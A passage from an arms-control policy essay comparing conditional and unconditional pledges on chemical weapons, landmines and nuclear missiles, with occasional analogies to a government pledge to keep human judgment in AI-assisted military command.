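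Germany was also poorly prepared. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) explains that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, and that early victories without gas and later shortages of raw materials made gas a low priority. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro nevertheless thinks that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. The historian Edward Spiers, quoted by Schmidt, considered lack of preparedness "a principal reason" why none of the major belligerents used chemical or biological weapons against another.

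These two explanations overlap, because an army that fears retaliation has less reason to prepare for gas warfare, and being unprepared makes it more vulnerable to retaliation. Beliefs about the enemy's weapons also mattered as much as actual stocks. Only Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than mustard gas, but it was deterred partly because its experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too.

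Moral aversion is harder to assess. Roosevelt called gas inhuman and seems to have meant it. But in July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas on Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. Germany had not used gas in its war with Britain, so using it would have broken Britain's promise. The chiefs advised against it on military grounds, including the likely retaliation.

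According to an American Legion article (2013), deterrence cannot explain the many wars in which a state had chemical weapons but did not use them against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. These cases are good reason to think that something else also restrains states, whether aversion to gas or doubts about its usefulness. But they are weak evidence about Germany and Britain, since each could retaliate against the other.

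For these two, fear seems the best single explanation, strengthened by unreadiness. How much the conditional pledges contributed is less clear, since the enemy's arsenal would have caused fear without any promise. The pledges did add an assurance that a side which held back would not be attacked with gas, but Churchill's request shows that this assurance was weaker than it sounded.

### The cost of keeping the threat credible

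A state that threatens retaliation in kind must be able to carry it out. In June 1943 the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service announced that it could deliver gas with bombs, artillery and mortar shells, landmines, grenades and aircraft spray tanks. The country had to maintain factories, stores and trained crews for each of these, even though it hoped never to use gas in the war.

After the war the United States kept a large chemical stockpile and reserved the right to retaliate with it. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon reaffirmed that the country would not use lethal chemical weapons first, and extended the promise to incapacitating chemicals. American production stopped the same year. By August 1990 most of the old munitions were not considered reliable, according to *America's Options If Iraq Uses Chemical Weapons* (Johns, 1990).

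The Reagan administration wanted new chemical weapons to counter a large Soviet programme. It chose binary munitions, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until the shell or bomb is in flight, when they mix to form a nerve agent. These were safer to store and move than the old weapons, and producing them did not breach the Protocol. But Congress repeatedly refused to fund them, and in 1983 Vice-President George Bush twice broke tied Senate votes in favour of the weapons. Production of binary artillery shells began in December 1987.

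The conditional pledge gave supporters of these shells a strong argument, though it did not force Washington to build them. If the threat of retaliation kept the Soviet Union from using gas, letting the weapons decay would weaken that restraint. Soviet planners could make the same argument about their own stocks. A condition meant to prevent the use of gas gave both sides a reason to keep making it. This kind of hedging would take a different form with AI in command.

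The forces also needed training, though much of it was for defence. According to Johns, a typical US Army division in 1990 had 215 specialists in detecting chemicals, decontamination and chemical warfare tactics. A state that gives up chemical retaliation still needs most of these people, because its enemies may still have chemical weapons.

### Bush's statement of May 1991

Bush, who had cast those votes as vice-president, gave up the right to retaliate once he was president. On 13 May 1991, less than three months after the Gulf War, his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991) announced that the United States was giving up chemical weapons and would not use them "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state". The words "any state" extended the promise to countries that stayed outside the treaty then under negotiation in Geneva. The United States would therefore still be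 bound if Iraq refused to join and attacked American troops with gas.

But the promise would take effect only when the treaty entered into force, and the United States kept its right to retaliate until then, another six years. Bush waited for a treaty, though not for every rival to disarm, so Spring (1991), in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, was only partly right to criticise him for renouncing chemical weapons unilaterally. As finally agreed, the treaty needed ratification by any 65 states, so no single rival could delay the American promise by refusing to join.

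In the same statement, Bush also committed the country "unconditionally" to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. This replaced an earlier demand, which Spring describes, to keep a small arsenal until every country had agreed to eliminate its own. Under that demand, a single holdout could have kept the American reserve in place indefinitely, and other states could have cited the reserve as a reason to keep theirs. Bush proposed that all states make the same two promises, but did not make either of his conditional on their agreement.

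Bush also reaffirmed that the United States would impose "all appropriate sanctions" on violators, especially any state that used the weapons. He was giving up retaliation with chemical weapons but still promising to respond by other means.

Negotiators completed the treaty on 7 August 1992 (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The 1994 paper calls Bush's decision a mistake but credits both it and an American concession on inspections with speeding up the talks. Opponents of the decision had little reason to exaggerate this benefit. The end of the Cold War and fear of Iraqi gas must also have helped, so we cannot say how quickly the talks would have moved without the decision.

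### "Never under any circumstances"

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. The treaty therefore prohibits the hedging that the Protocol had allowed. Zanders points out that each member commits itself separately, so the ban still binds it whatever any other state does, member or not.

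Members also cannot restore the old condition through a reservation. Under *Article XXII*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the treaty's articles "shall not be subject to reservations". The 1994 paper called this an assault on the prerogatives of the US Senate, which often attaches reservations to treaties. The Senate added 28 conditions when it approved the Convention in April 1997, but none kept a right to retaliate with gas.

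States can still revoke the promise. *Article I*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, lists an article on the right to withdraw. The terms resemble the "supreme interests" clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and require 90 days' notice, so a state attacked with gas could leave, rearm and retaliate, but not in the middle of a battle.

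A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would still be bound by the Geneva Protocol, subject to any reservation it still had. Most states that made such reservations have withdrawn them, though often slowly. Britain gave up its right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 but kept its right to retaliate with chemical weapons at that time, and Russia withdrew the Soviet reservations only in 2001. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) called on the remaining states to withdraw theirs. No state voted against it, and two abstained.

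The Convention also settled an argument about tear gas. Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it exempted CS, a newer riot-control agent, saying that CS was harmless. The United States had used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the Protocol did not apply. The Convention lets police use such agents but forbids them as "a method of warfare". Under the Protocol, it had been easier for a government to reinterpret the ban than to use its reserved right to retaliate, because a government that said it was not using a chemical weapon did not have to prove that its enemy had used one first.

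### Whether only gas deters gas

Spring argued that an enemy could now gas American troops without fear of being gassed in return, and that a president would have to choose between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. A promise meant to reduce suffering could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war. The 1994 paper added large-scale conventional attack as a possible response, but warned that the government was cutting the forces such an attack would require. Both papers argued that the United States should keep a small chemical arsenal for deterrence.

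They also made a tactical argument. Protective suits are hot, clumsy and hard to talk in, and soldiers can work in them only briefly in the desert. Johns noted that the threat of American gas would force Iraqi troops to wear them too. Without that threat, only the side that kept its promise would have to fight in suits. Sanctions or air strikes may hurt the attacker more, but they do not remove this disadvantage.

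Even so, a response only has to hurt the attacker more than the attack helps him, and conventional weapons can do that. In 1990 Johns recommended keeping the chemical option, but the main response he proposed to an Iraqi gas attack was conventional. The United States would strike weapons plants, industry and above all Saddam Hussein, who had to believe that he would not survive using gas. Johns also advised keeping Saddam uncertain about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons, while reserving them for a last resort.

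The United States gave similar warnings in January 1991. In a letter, Bush warned Saddam of "a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. James Baker, the secretary of state, told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that a nuclear response was possible. According to Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, the president had already ruled one out.

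Iraq had gas but did not use it against the coalition. The warnings may not explain why, since the letter that warned Iraq against using gas also threatened it over the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraqi forces still set more than 600 wells on fire. Bombing had also disrupted Iraq's forces, and its troops were less prepared for gas than their opponents. The United States still had its own chemical weapons, and Iraq could not be sure that they would stay in storage. The war shows that a government can rely mainly on threats other than chemical retaliation, but not how much those threats influenced Iraq.

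A president who is vague about using nuclear weapons but privately rejects their use is bluffing, and if the bluff fails he must either back down in public or do what he had judged wrong. The United States later reduced this ambiguity in its 2010 nuclear policy. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that honoured the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and warned that a chemical attack by such a state would meet a "devastating conventional military response". It reserved the right to revise the promise if biological weapons became more dangerous, but made no such exception for chemical weapons.

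### Violations under the old rule and the new

Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s was the worst failure of the conditional rule. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Iraq had joined with reservations. Iraq used mustard gas from 1983 and later nerve agents, causing tens of thousands of Iranian casualties. Zanders reads the Protocol as leaving Iran free to respond in kind. But Iran began the war without a chemical arsenal, so the right to retaliate did not help it when it most needed a deterrent. It later started a chemical weapons programme, but UN investigators never confirmed that it used gas.

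Governments also responded weakly by other means. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions, and several Western and Arab governments preferred Iraq to Iran. In September 1988, after the fighting had stopped, President Ronald Reagan called for an international conference, which met in Paris the following January. Iraq had used gas for five years with few diplomatic consequences, which counts against any pledge that depends for enforcement on governments that would prefer to ignore violations.

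Syria broke the unconditional rule. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force, it joined the Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But its government kept some weapons and used them. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on use, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

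In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. The strike did not stop the use of chlorine. A year later, after an attack in Douma killed more than 40 people, American, British and French forces hit three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Reports of chemical attacks fell sharply afterwards. The strikes may have contributed, but the Syrian government had also just retaken the suburbs where it had been using gas, and had less need for it.

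The Syrian case gives the critics some support, because the Syrian government exploited a ban that other states were keeping. But an American chemical arsenal would probably not have deterred it. The victims were mostly rebels and civilians inside Syria, and no American president would plausibly have gassed Syrian soldiers on their behalf. In 2017 the United States still had nerve agents awaiting destruction in Kentucky, yet it responded to a chemical attack in Syria with conventional missiles.

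Russia's war in Ukraine is a harder test, because the accused is a nuclear power that other states cannot easily punish by force. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and had also used riot-control agents as a method of warfare. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected near the front contained the riot-control agent CS, but it did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

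Britain, the European Union and the United States imposed sanctions, which have apparently not stopped the attacks. Russia mostly uses the agents to drive soldiers out of trenches so that other weapons can hit them, which gives it a limited advantage. Still, Ukraine's supporters did not begin making chemical weapons in response. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023, during the war and years after the Syrian violations. It finished 16 years later than Bush had promised, mainly because of technical problems and local opposition to burning the weapons.

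Neither the Protocol nor the Convention stopped a determined state from using chemical weapons against victims who could not retaliate. They differed more in what they encouraged other states to do. The Protocol left the main powers free to match each other's arsenals, and the violations of the 1980s occurred while more states were acquiring chemical weapons. Under the Convention, members have responded to violations with investigations, sanctions and missile strikes, and none has openly left the treaty to rearm.

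### Why gas was easier to give up

This record owes a good deal to the limited military value of gas. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* recounts that both sides in the First World War expected gas to break the stalemate by killing more of the enemy, which it failed to do. The inventor of one British delivery device had calculated that mass production would reduce the cost of killing a German to sixteen shillings. But masks improved, the wind was unreliable, and attackers had to cross ground they had contaminated. By 1991 the United States could destroy most targets more reliably with conventional weapons, so it lost little by renouncing gas. An air force might lose much more by giving up software that can plan in under a minute.

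Inspectors can also count shells and watch a furnace destroy them. Critics doubted that this would be enough, and the 1994 paper quotes contractors who had told the Pentagon in 1991 that detecting most types of cheating would be "highly unlikely, if not impossible". Syria's hidden weapons proved them partly right. But gas leaves traces in soil and blood, and the OPCW could identify sarin from Khan Shaykhun although it could not safely visit the site. If the staff of a headquarters stop weighing its plans, they leave no comparable physical evidence.

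The United States renounced chemical retaliation as part of a treaty that now has 193 members and provides for inspections, limits on chemical trade with non-members, and a common procedure for accusing a violator. Bush kept the right to retaliate until the treaty took effect. A government that pledged tomorrow to keep human judgment in military command, whatever its rivals did, would do so without any such system.

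## Landmines: restraint without a reciprocity condition, and its reversal

Since the 1990s the United States has restricted its use of anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, without joining the treaty that bans them. Nearly all the restrictions were executive policies that a later president could cancel, and none depended on whether Russia, China or North Korea did the same. The treaty's members went further by promising to give up the weapon whatever their enemies did, and none withdrew for a quarter of a century. In 2025 five members gave notice that they were leaving, and the American government dropped most of its limits.

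### American limits from 1992 to 2014

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that banned exports of anti-personnel mines for one year, and Congress later extended the ban several times. American forces could still make, store and use mines, so the ban had little effect on them. Its sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, hoped that other exporters would follow, and several did, but the ban did not depend on their doing so.

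President Bill Clinton called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel landmines. Two years later he gave up mines that stay live indefinitely, except in Korea and for training. But in September 1997 he refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty because the other negotiators would not accept two exceptions. He wanted to keep mines for some years in Korea, where a large North Korean army stood close to Seoul, and to keep the anti-personnel mines that stop soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines. In 1998 he set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon could find and field suitable alternatives, a condition that required nothing of North Korea.

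President George W. Bush dropped that aim in February 2004. He promised that after 2010 American forces would not use "persistent" mines, which have no mechanism to destroy or disable them after a set time, anywhere. The promise also covered anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not ban. But he kept mines that destroy themselves, with no limit on where or for how long American forces could use them. His administration argued that civilians suffered mainly from mines that stayed live after a war, and that soldiers still needed the self-destructing ones.

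President Barack Obama moved back toward the treaty. In June 2014, after a five-year review, his administration banned the production and purchase of anti-personnel mines, ordered a study of alternatives, and said it was looking for solutions that would "ultimately" allow the country to join, according to Just Security. That September it gave up using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The Department of Defense (2014) also promised to begin destroying stocks not needed to defend South Korea. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that the United States had handed over to South Korea the mines in Korea's demilitarised zone, which officials often cited as the obstacle to joining.

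### Cancellation, restoration and a second cancellation

President Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy on 31 January 2020. The White House said the policy could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage during a conflict against our adversaries". In *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), Defence Secretary Mark Esper wrote that "long-term, strategic competition" had become the central challenge, and that mines were a "force multiplier" against enemies who might have more troops. Senior regional commanders could now authorise the use of non-persistent mines anywhere in the world in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Each mine had to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature to deactivate it. Esper kept George W. Bush's ban on persistent mines.

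Neither the White House nor Esper alleged that a rival had begun using mines against American forces. When asked whether tension with Iran explained the change, the Department of Defense said no and attributed it to its own review. Although the United States was dropping its own restraint, the department said it expected countries in the treaty, including American allies, to meet their obligations.

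The Pentagon kept the 2020 policy for more than a year under President Joe Biden while it reviewed Esper's reasons, as Janes reported. In June 2022 Biden restored the ban on use outside Korea and promised not to develop, produce or acquire the mines, or to transfer them except for clearance and destruction. He broke the promise on transfers in November 2024 by approving anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, and approved a second delivery twelve days later. Officials said Russian infantry were now advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Washington called the transfers a "limited exception". The 2022 policy contained no exception for a country under attack, so the administration had to add one.

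Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the second cancellation internally on 2 December 2025. In his memo for the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, he wrote that the country faced "one of the most dangerous security environments in its history". Most of his military argument repeated Esper's text word for word, including the phrase "force multiplier". Like Esper, he removed all geographic limits and gave commanders the authority to use non-persistent mines. He went further than the 2020 policy on old persistent mines, which Esper had continued to dispose of, by limiting disposal to mines that were unsafe or did not work.

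Esper had cited a study that the Pentagon finished in 2018, whereas Hegseth rescinded the existing policy before ordering a review. He set a 90-day deadline and listed what he expected the review to recommend, including no geographic limits. The review was due on 2 March 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a result or a new policy by early December, so the interim rules attached to the memo probably still apply. According to FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, weapons experts reported later in March that the United States had scattered anti-tank mines (which the treaty does not ban) near Shiraz in Iran, its first major use of such mines since 1991.

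No exception in this record depended on a rival's restraint. Each concerned a place, a substitute or a type of mine, except the one Biden improvised for Ukraine. The executive made every reversal alone, and the rule on using mines outside Korea changed four times between 2014 and 2025 without a vote in Congress. Trump used the same executive power in June 2026 to order a new version of Directive 3000.09.

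The export ban, which began as a statute, lasted much longer, and the United States transferred no anti-personnel mines until 2024. That suggests a statute is harder to abandon, although a ban on exports also restricts an army much less than a ban on use. American use of mines also changed less than American policy did. Abramson reports only one American use of the banned mines since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002, even though three administrations had allowed their use well beyond Korea for part of that time. An enemy who relied on the policy in force to predict American conduct would often have expected minefields that the United States did not lay.

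### The treaty and the states that left it

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. The ban also covers mines with timers that disable them. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so a member at war with any of them would have to keep its promise even if its enemy laid mines.

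A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five countries border Russia, and all said that its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed their security. In March 2025, ministers from Poland and the Baltic states had recommended leaving, arguing that their armies needed more freedom in choosing how to defend NATO's eastern border. Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland and Poland joined in 2012, but they now judged the danger to be greater.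 Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since planned to produce mines again.

The treaty had 166 members before these withdrawals, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey. The five departures reduced membership to 161, and Lebanon's accession in 2026 raised it to 162, the figure in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the treaty in time to benefit. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it had suspended the treaty's operation from 17 July. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine may have used mines itself before the suspension. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, apparently including mines dropped by drones, though the scale is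 unclear.

Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty. The ICBL, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the ban, replied that the Convention did not authorise a suspension in these circumstances, and that the suspension could amount to a reservation, which the treaty forbids. PAX's *Joint statement on Ukraine's unlawful suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty* warned that other governments might suspend other humanitarian rules in wartime. Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected.

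On 5 December 2025 the members met without Ukraine and affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They also invited Ukraine to a "cooperative dialogue", a mild response to a member that says it has stopped complying. By August 2026 Ukraine had neither resumed its obligations nor given notice of withdrawal, according to Mine Action Review's *Anti-personnel mines*.

This restriction on wartime withdrawal gives a government that expects a war good reason to leave while it still can. The five did so in peacetime, avoiding the restriction that Ukraine faces. If a pledge on human judgment in command had the same restriction, the states that most fear an automated enemy might leave before any fighting begins.

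### Four routes of erosion

The American and treaty records contain four different ways for a pledge to lose its hold:

- **Growing exceptions.** The government keeps the rule but adds cases in which it does not apply. Biden's policy excepted Korea in 2022 and, in effect, Ukraine in 2024.
- **Reinterpretation.** The government claims to respect the rule while changing what counts as a breach. Ukraine called its refusal to apply the treaty a suspension, although the treaty has no provision for one.
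- **Reversal by a successor.** A new government openly cancels what an earlier one promised, as Trump did in 2020 and 2025.
- **Imitation of a rival outside the rule.** The government abandons the restraint because a rival that never accepted it seems to gain from the forbidden act. The five withdrawals come closest to this.

The routes can overlap, as they do in the American distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines. This distinction began as an open choice to limit one type, but it also lets officials present the remaining mines as a solved problem. According to Hegseth's memo, mines that reliably disable themselves adequately reduce the risk to civilians. The Stimson Center objects that the American stock dates from 1997 or earlier, that nobody can predict how often such old mechanisms will fail, and that a working mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

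Political scientists have written more about how norms, or shared standards of behaviour, spread than about how they decay. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade some governments, others follow quickly once perhaps a third have agreed, and eventually nobody questions the rule. Ryder McKeown argued in *Norm Regress* (2009), a study of American policy on torture after 2001, that the process can reverse when a powerful state's officials challenge a settled rule and make it debatable again.

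American landmine policy fits McKeown's account only in part, because officials never came to take the ban on use for granted. His argument is more relevant to what other governments do next. Leahy, quoted in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, said that the Pentagon's new policy "invites other nations to do the same". The five withdrawals do not support this, because all five governments had given notice months before Hegseth wrote his memo. Biden's deliveries of mines to Ukraine came before the withdrawals and may have made leaving less embarrassing, but the departing governments cited Russia as their reason.

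Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), put more weight on punishment. They argue that if some states break a rule without being punished, others follow. On this view the treaty is in trouble, because members only noted the withdrawals "with regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that even this wording was too weak. So far no sixth withdrawal has taken effect, but less than a year has passed since Poland's.

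In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about whether a rule applies to a particular case, which can make it clearer and stronger, from disputes about whether the rule is right at all, which tend to weaken it. Ukraine's suspension was largely of the first kind, and it led the members to state plainly that the treaty holds in wartime. The five withdrawals are more damaging because the governments, though they followed the correct procedure and promised to respect humanitarian law, rejected the treaty's central claim that no army needs this weapon.

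### Whether the ban failed only next to Russia

Defenders of the treaty can point to the more than 55 million mines its members have destroyed. Norwegian People's Aid (2025), speaking for several campaign groups, told the members that the actions of a few states did not diminish what they had achieved. Russia and Myanmar, which laid mines extensively in 2024 and 2025, had never promised not to. On this account, unconditional restraint generally works well, and states abandoned it only where a threatening neighbour had stayed outside the treaty.

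A country with no prospect of invasion gives up little when it renounces mines, so the continued membership of most of the 162 remaining states is weak evidence of how the rule performs under pressure. At the start of 2025, eight members shared a land border with Russia. Five have since left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended its obligations. The other two are Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally. The five did not decide independently, since four of them announced a joint recommendation to withdraw, but the treaty still has a poor record among the states that most feared Russia.

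Fear of Russia did not lead every neighbour to leave the treaty, since Norway stayed. Its foreign minister argued in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for others to use them. But Norway's border with Russia is in the Arctic and far shorter than Finland's, so Norway may have less use for mines. Lebanon is a stronger counter-example. It joined in 2026 although neighbouring Israel remains outside the treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) stresses that it did so in the midst of a crisis. However, Lebanon's army could hardly have stopped Israel with minefields.

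Two other cases show that trouble doesn't come only from neighbours outside the rule. In 2025 mines injured Thai soldiers near the border with Cambodia, although both countries are members of the treaty. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied. Thailand also responded by other means, remaining in the treaty and pursuing its complaint through it. The United States has no hostile neighbour, yet it dropped its limits on mines twice.

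Beliefs about the usefulness of mines probably explain some of the policy choices that cannot be explained by a state's neighbours. When the ban was new, many soldiers doubted that mines were useful. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group, quotes General Alfred Gray, a former head of the US Marine Corps, who said in 1995 that he knew of no situation from Korea to the Gulf War in which American mines had truly channelled the enemy. Congressional auditors later found that the Pentagon had supplied no evidence of the mines' effect in the Gulf. Since 2022 armies have watched minefields slow attacks in Ukraine, and governments near Russia have concluded that forgoing mines would be a greater disadvantage than they had thought. Campaigners dispute that conclusion. The ICRC (2026) still maintained on 30 November that any use of mines, by anyone and anywhere, deserves condemnation.

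### What a reciprocity clause would have changed

Whether a condition tied to rivals would have kept these states committed for longer depends heavily on what triggers it. The table applies three possible triggers to the cases above. For the United States, it assumes that the country's own policy had contained such a condition.

| Trigger | The five that left, in 2025 | Ukraine, after the 2022 invasion | United States, in 2020 and 2025 |
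|---|---|---|---|
| A likely enemy is outside the treaty | Free from the start | Free from the start | Free from the start |
| An enemy state lays mines against it | Still bound | Free | Still bound |
| Another state invades it | Still bound | Free | Still bound |

The first trigger would hardly have restrained any state that feared Russia, and the five would never have had to destroy their mines. The second trigger copies the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but it suits gas better than mines. With gas, states usually worried that an attacker would use it first. Mines are most useful to a defender, who wants them in the ground before the enemy's tanks arrive, and an invader may have no reason to lay any until it has taken territory.

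An invasion clause comes closest to what the five governments seem to want, which is to have mines ready and lay them if war comes. It might have kept all five in the treaty, and Ukraine could have used mines without breaking it. But the treaty would also have had to permit stockpiles, because a state can't lay mines on the day of an invasion if it has none. Many of the 55 million mines that members destroyed might then still be in storage. The treaty would probably have kept more members, but all of them would have had weaker obligations.

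A clause of the second or third kind would have exposed the weakness of the United States' stated reasons. To invoke it, Esper and Hegseth would have had to claim that an enemy state had mined or invaded American territory or attacked American forces with mines, and neither did. They could still have cancelled the clause along with the rest of the policy, because the president didn't need anyone's consent.

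A government could pledge to keep human judgment in every campaign unless another state invaded it. False alarms would be rare, because an invasion, unlike delegation to AI, is easy to see. But the pledge would lapse on the first day of the war, when the government's commanders would be under the greatest pressure to approve plans without reading them.

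## Missile, nuclear test and satellite pledges tied to what rivals do

None of the landmine policies contained a trigger, so we can only guess how one would have worked. Washington and Moscow have attached conditions to promises about missiles and nuclear tests, and in several cases the specified event later happened, or a government said it had. Their most successful exchange, though, began when one side took a step that hardly depended on the other's response.

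### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He telephoned Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev just before the announcement, and Gorbachev called back on 5 October with matching cuts, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*. Bush announced more steps on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded the next day.

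Susan Koch, who had worked on arms control in Bush's White House, describes the measures in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* as "unilateral-reciprocal", because the United States acted alone while challenging the other side to do the same. In a passage that appears in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, she adds that most of the American measures did not require a Soviet reply, which made them unconditional.

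The sequence resembles Osgood's plan, in which one state takes a first step and invites the other to respond. But Osgood wanted that step to be small and easy to check, and Bush's was very large. The commitments on both sides were also neither verifiable nor legally binding, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. They worked anyway, probably because both leaders wanted the result for its own sake. In the terms of the worked game, each side gained from restraint almost regardless of what the other did. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who would control Soviet warheads, and NATO had little remaining use for nuclear shells that would have landed in Germany. Some of Bush's steps also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

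American officials complained in the 2000s that Russia had not finished eliminating its army's warheads, but without verification, no inspector could settle the question. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, recommend the approach partly because executives can act quickly without their legislatures. However, the next executive can also reverse a pledge alone, as happened with landmines.

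### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev had earlier tried a conditional offer, with less success. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States also stopped testing.

The trigger was very clear, because the United States announced most of its tests and seismometers could detect all but the smallest. The United States tested again that month and conducted more than twenty tests before the moratorium ended. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of its own tests, that American weapons still needed testing, and that nobody could properly verify a halt.

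Gorbachev could have resumed testing in January 1986 under his own terms, but he extended the moratorium several times. He also let American scientists from a private group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which partly answered the objection about verification. The Soviet Union resumed testing only in February 1987, weeks after the first American test of that year.

A conditional pledge works on a rival that would rather both sides hold back than both go ahead. The offer failed because the Reagan administration preferred that both sides test, so the threat of Soviet tests did not persuade it to give up its own.

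### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. President Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would keep such missiles out of any region until American ones "are deployed there" (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

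The United States and its allies dismissed the offer almost immediately because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that year that the United States had told its allies Russia had four battalions with the missile, which would mean Russia was already violating the pledge when it made it.

Putin tried to meet this objection in October 2020. He suggested that inspectors confirm that the 9M729 was not in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of American missile-defence launchers in Poland and Romania. The exchange would have given both sides some shared evidence. The United States later said it was willing to discuss such measures but left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

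On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared. The ministry said the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to the Kyiv Independent. It pointed to Typhon, an American launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US Army had taken Typhon to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025 for exercises. The ministry also cited American plans to station missiles in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

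These facts only partly fit the 2019 promise, which applied region by region and concerned missiles the United States had deployed. Russia had a fair case in Asia, at least if a launcher brought in for an exercise counts as deployed. In Europe it could cite little more than plans and a containerised launcher that the US Navy had taken to a Danish island for an exercise in 2023. The original terms might have freed Russia from the promise in Asia but not in Europe, yet it claimed release everywhere.

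Washington said it was still keeping to the old treaty's limits, but Moscow said the United States was not, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no organization was responsible for settling the dispute.

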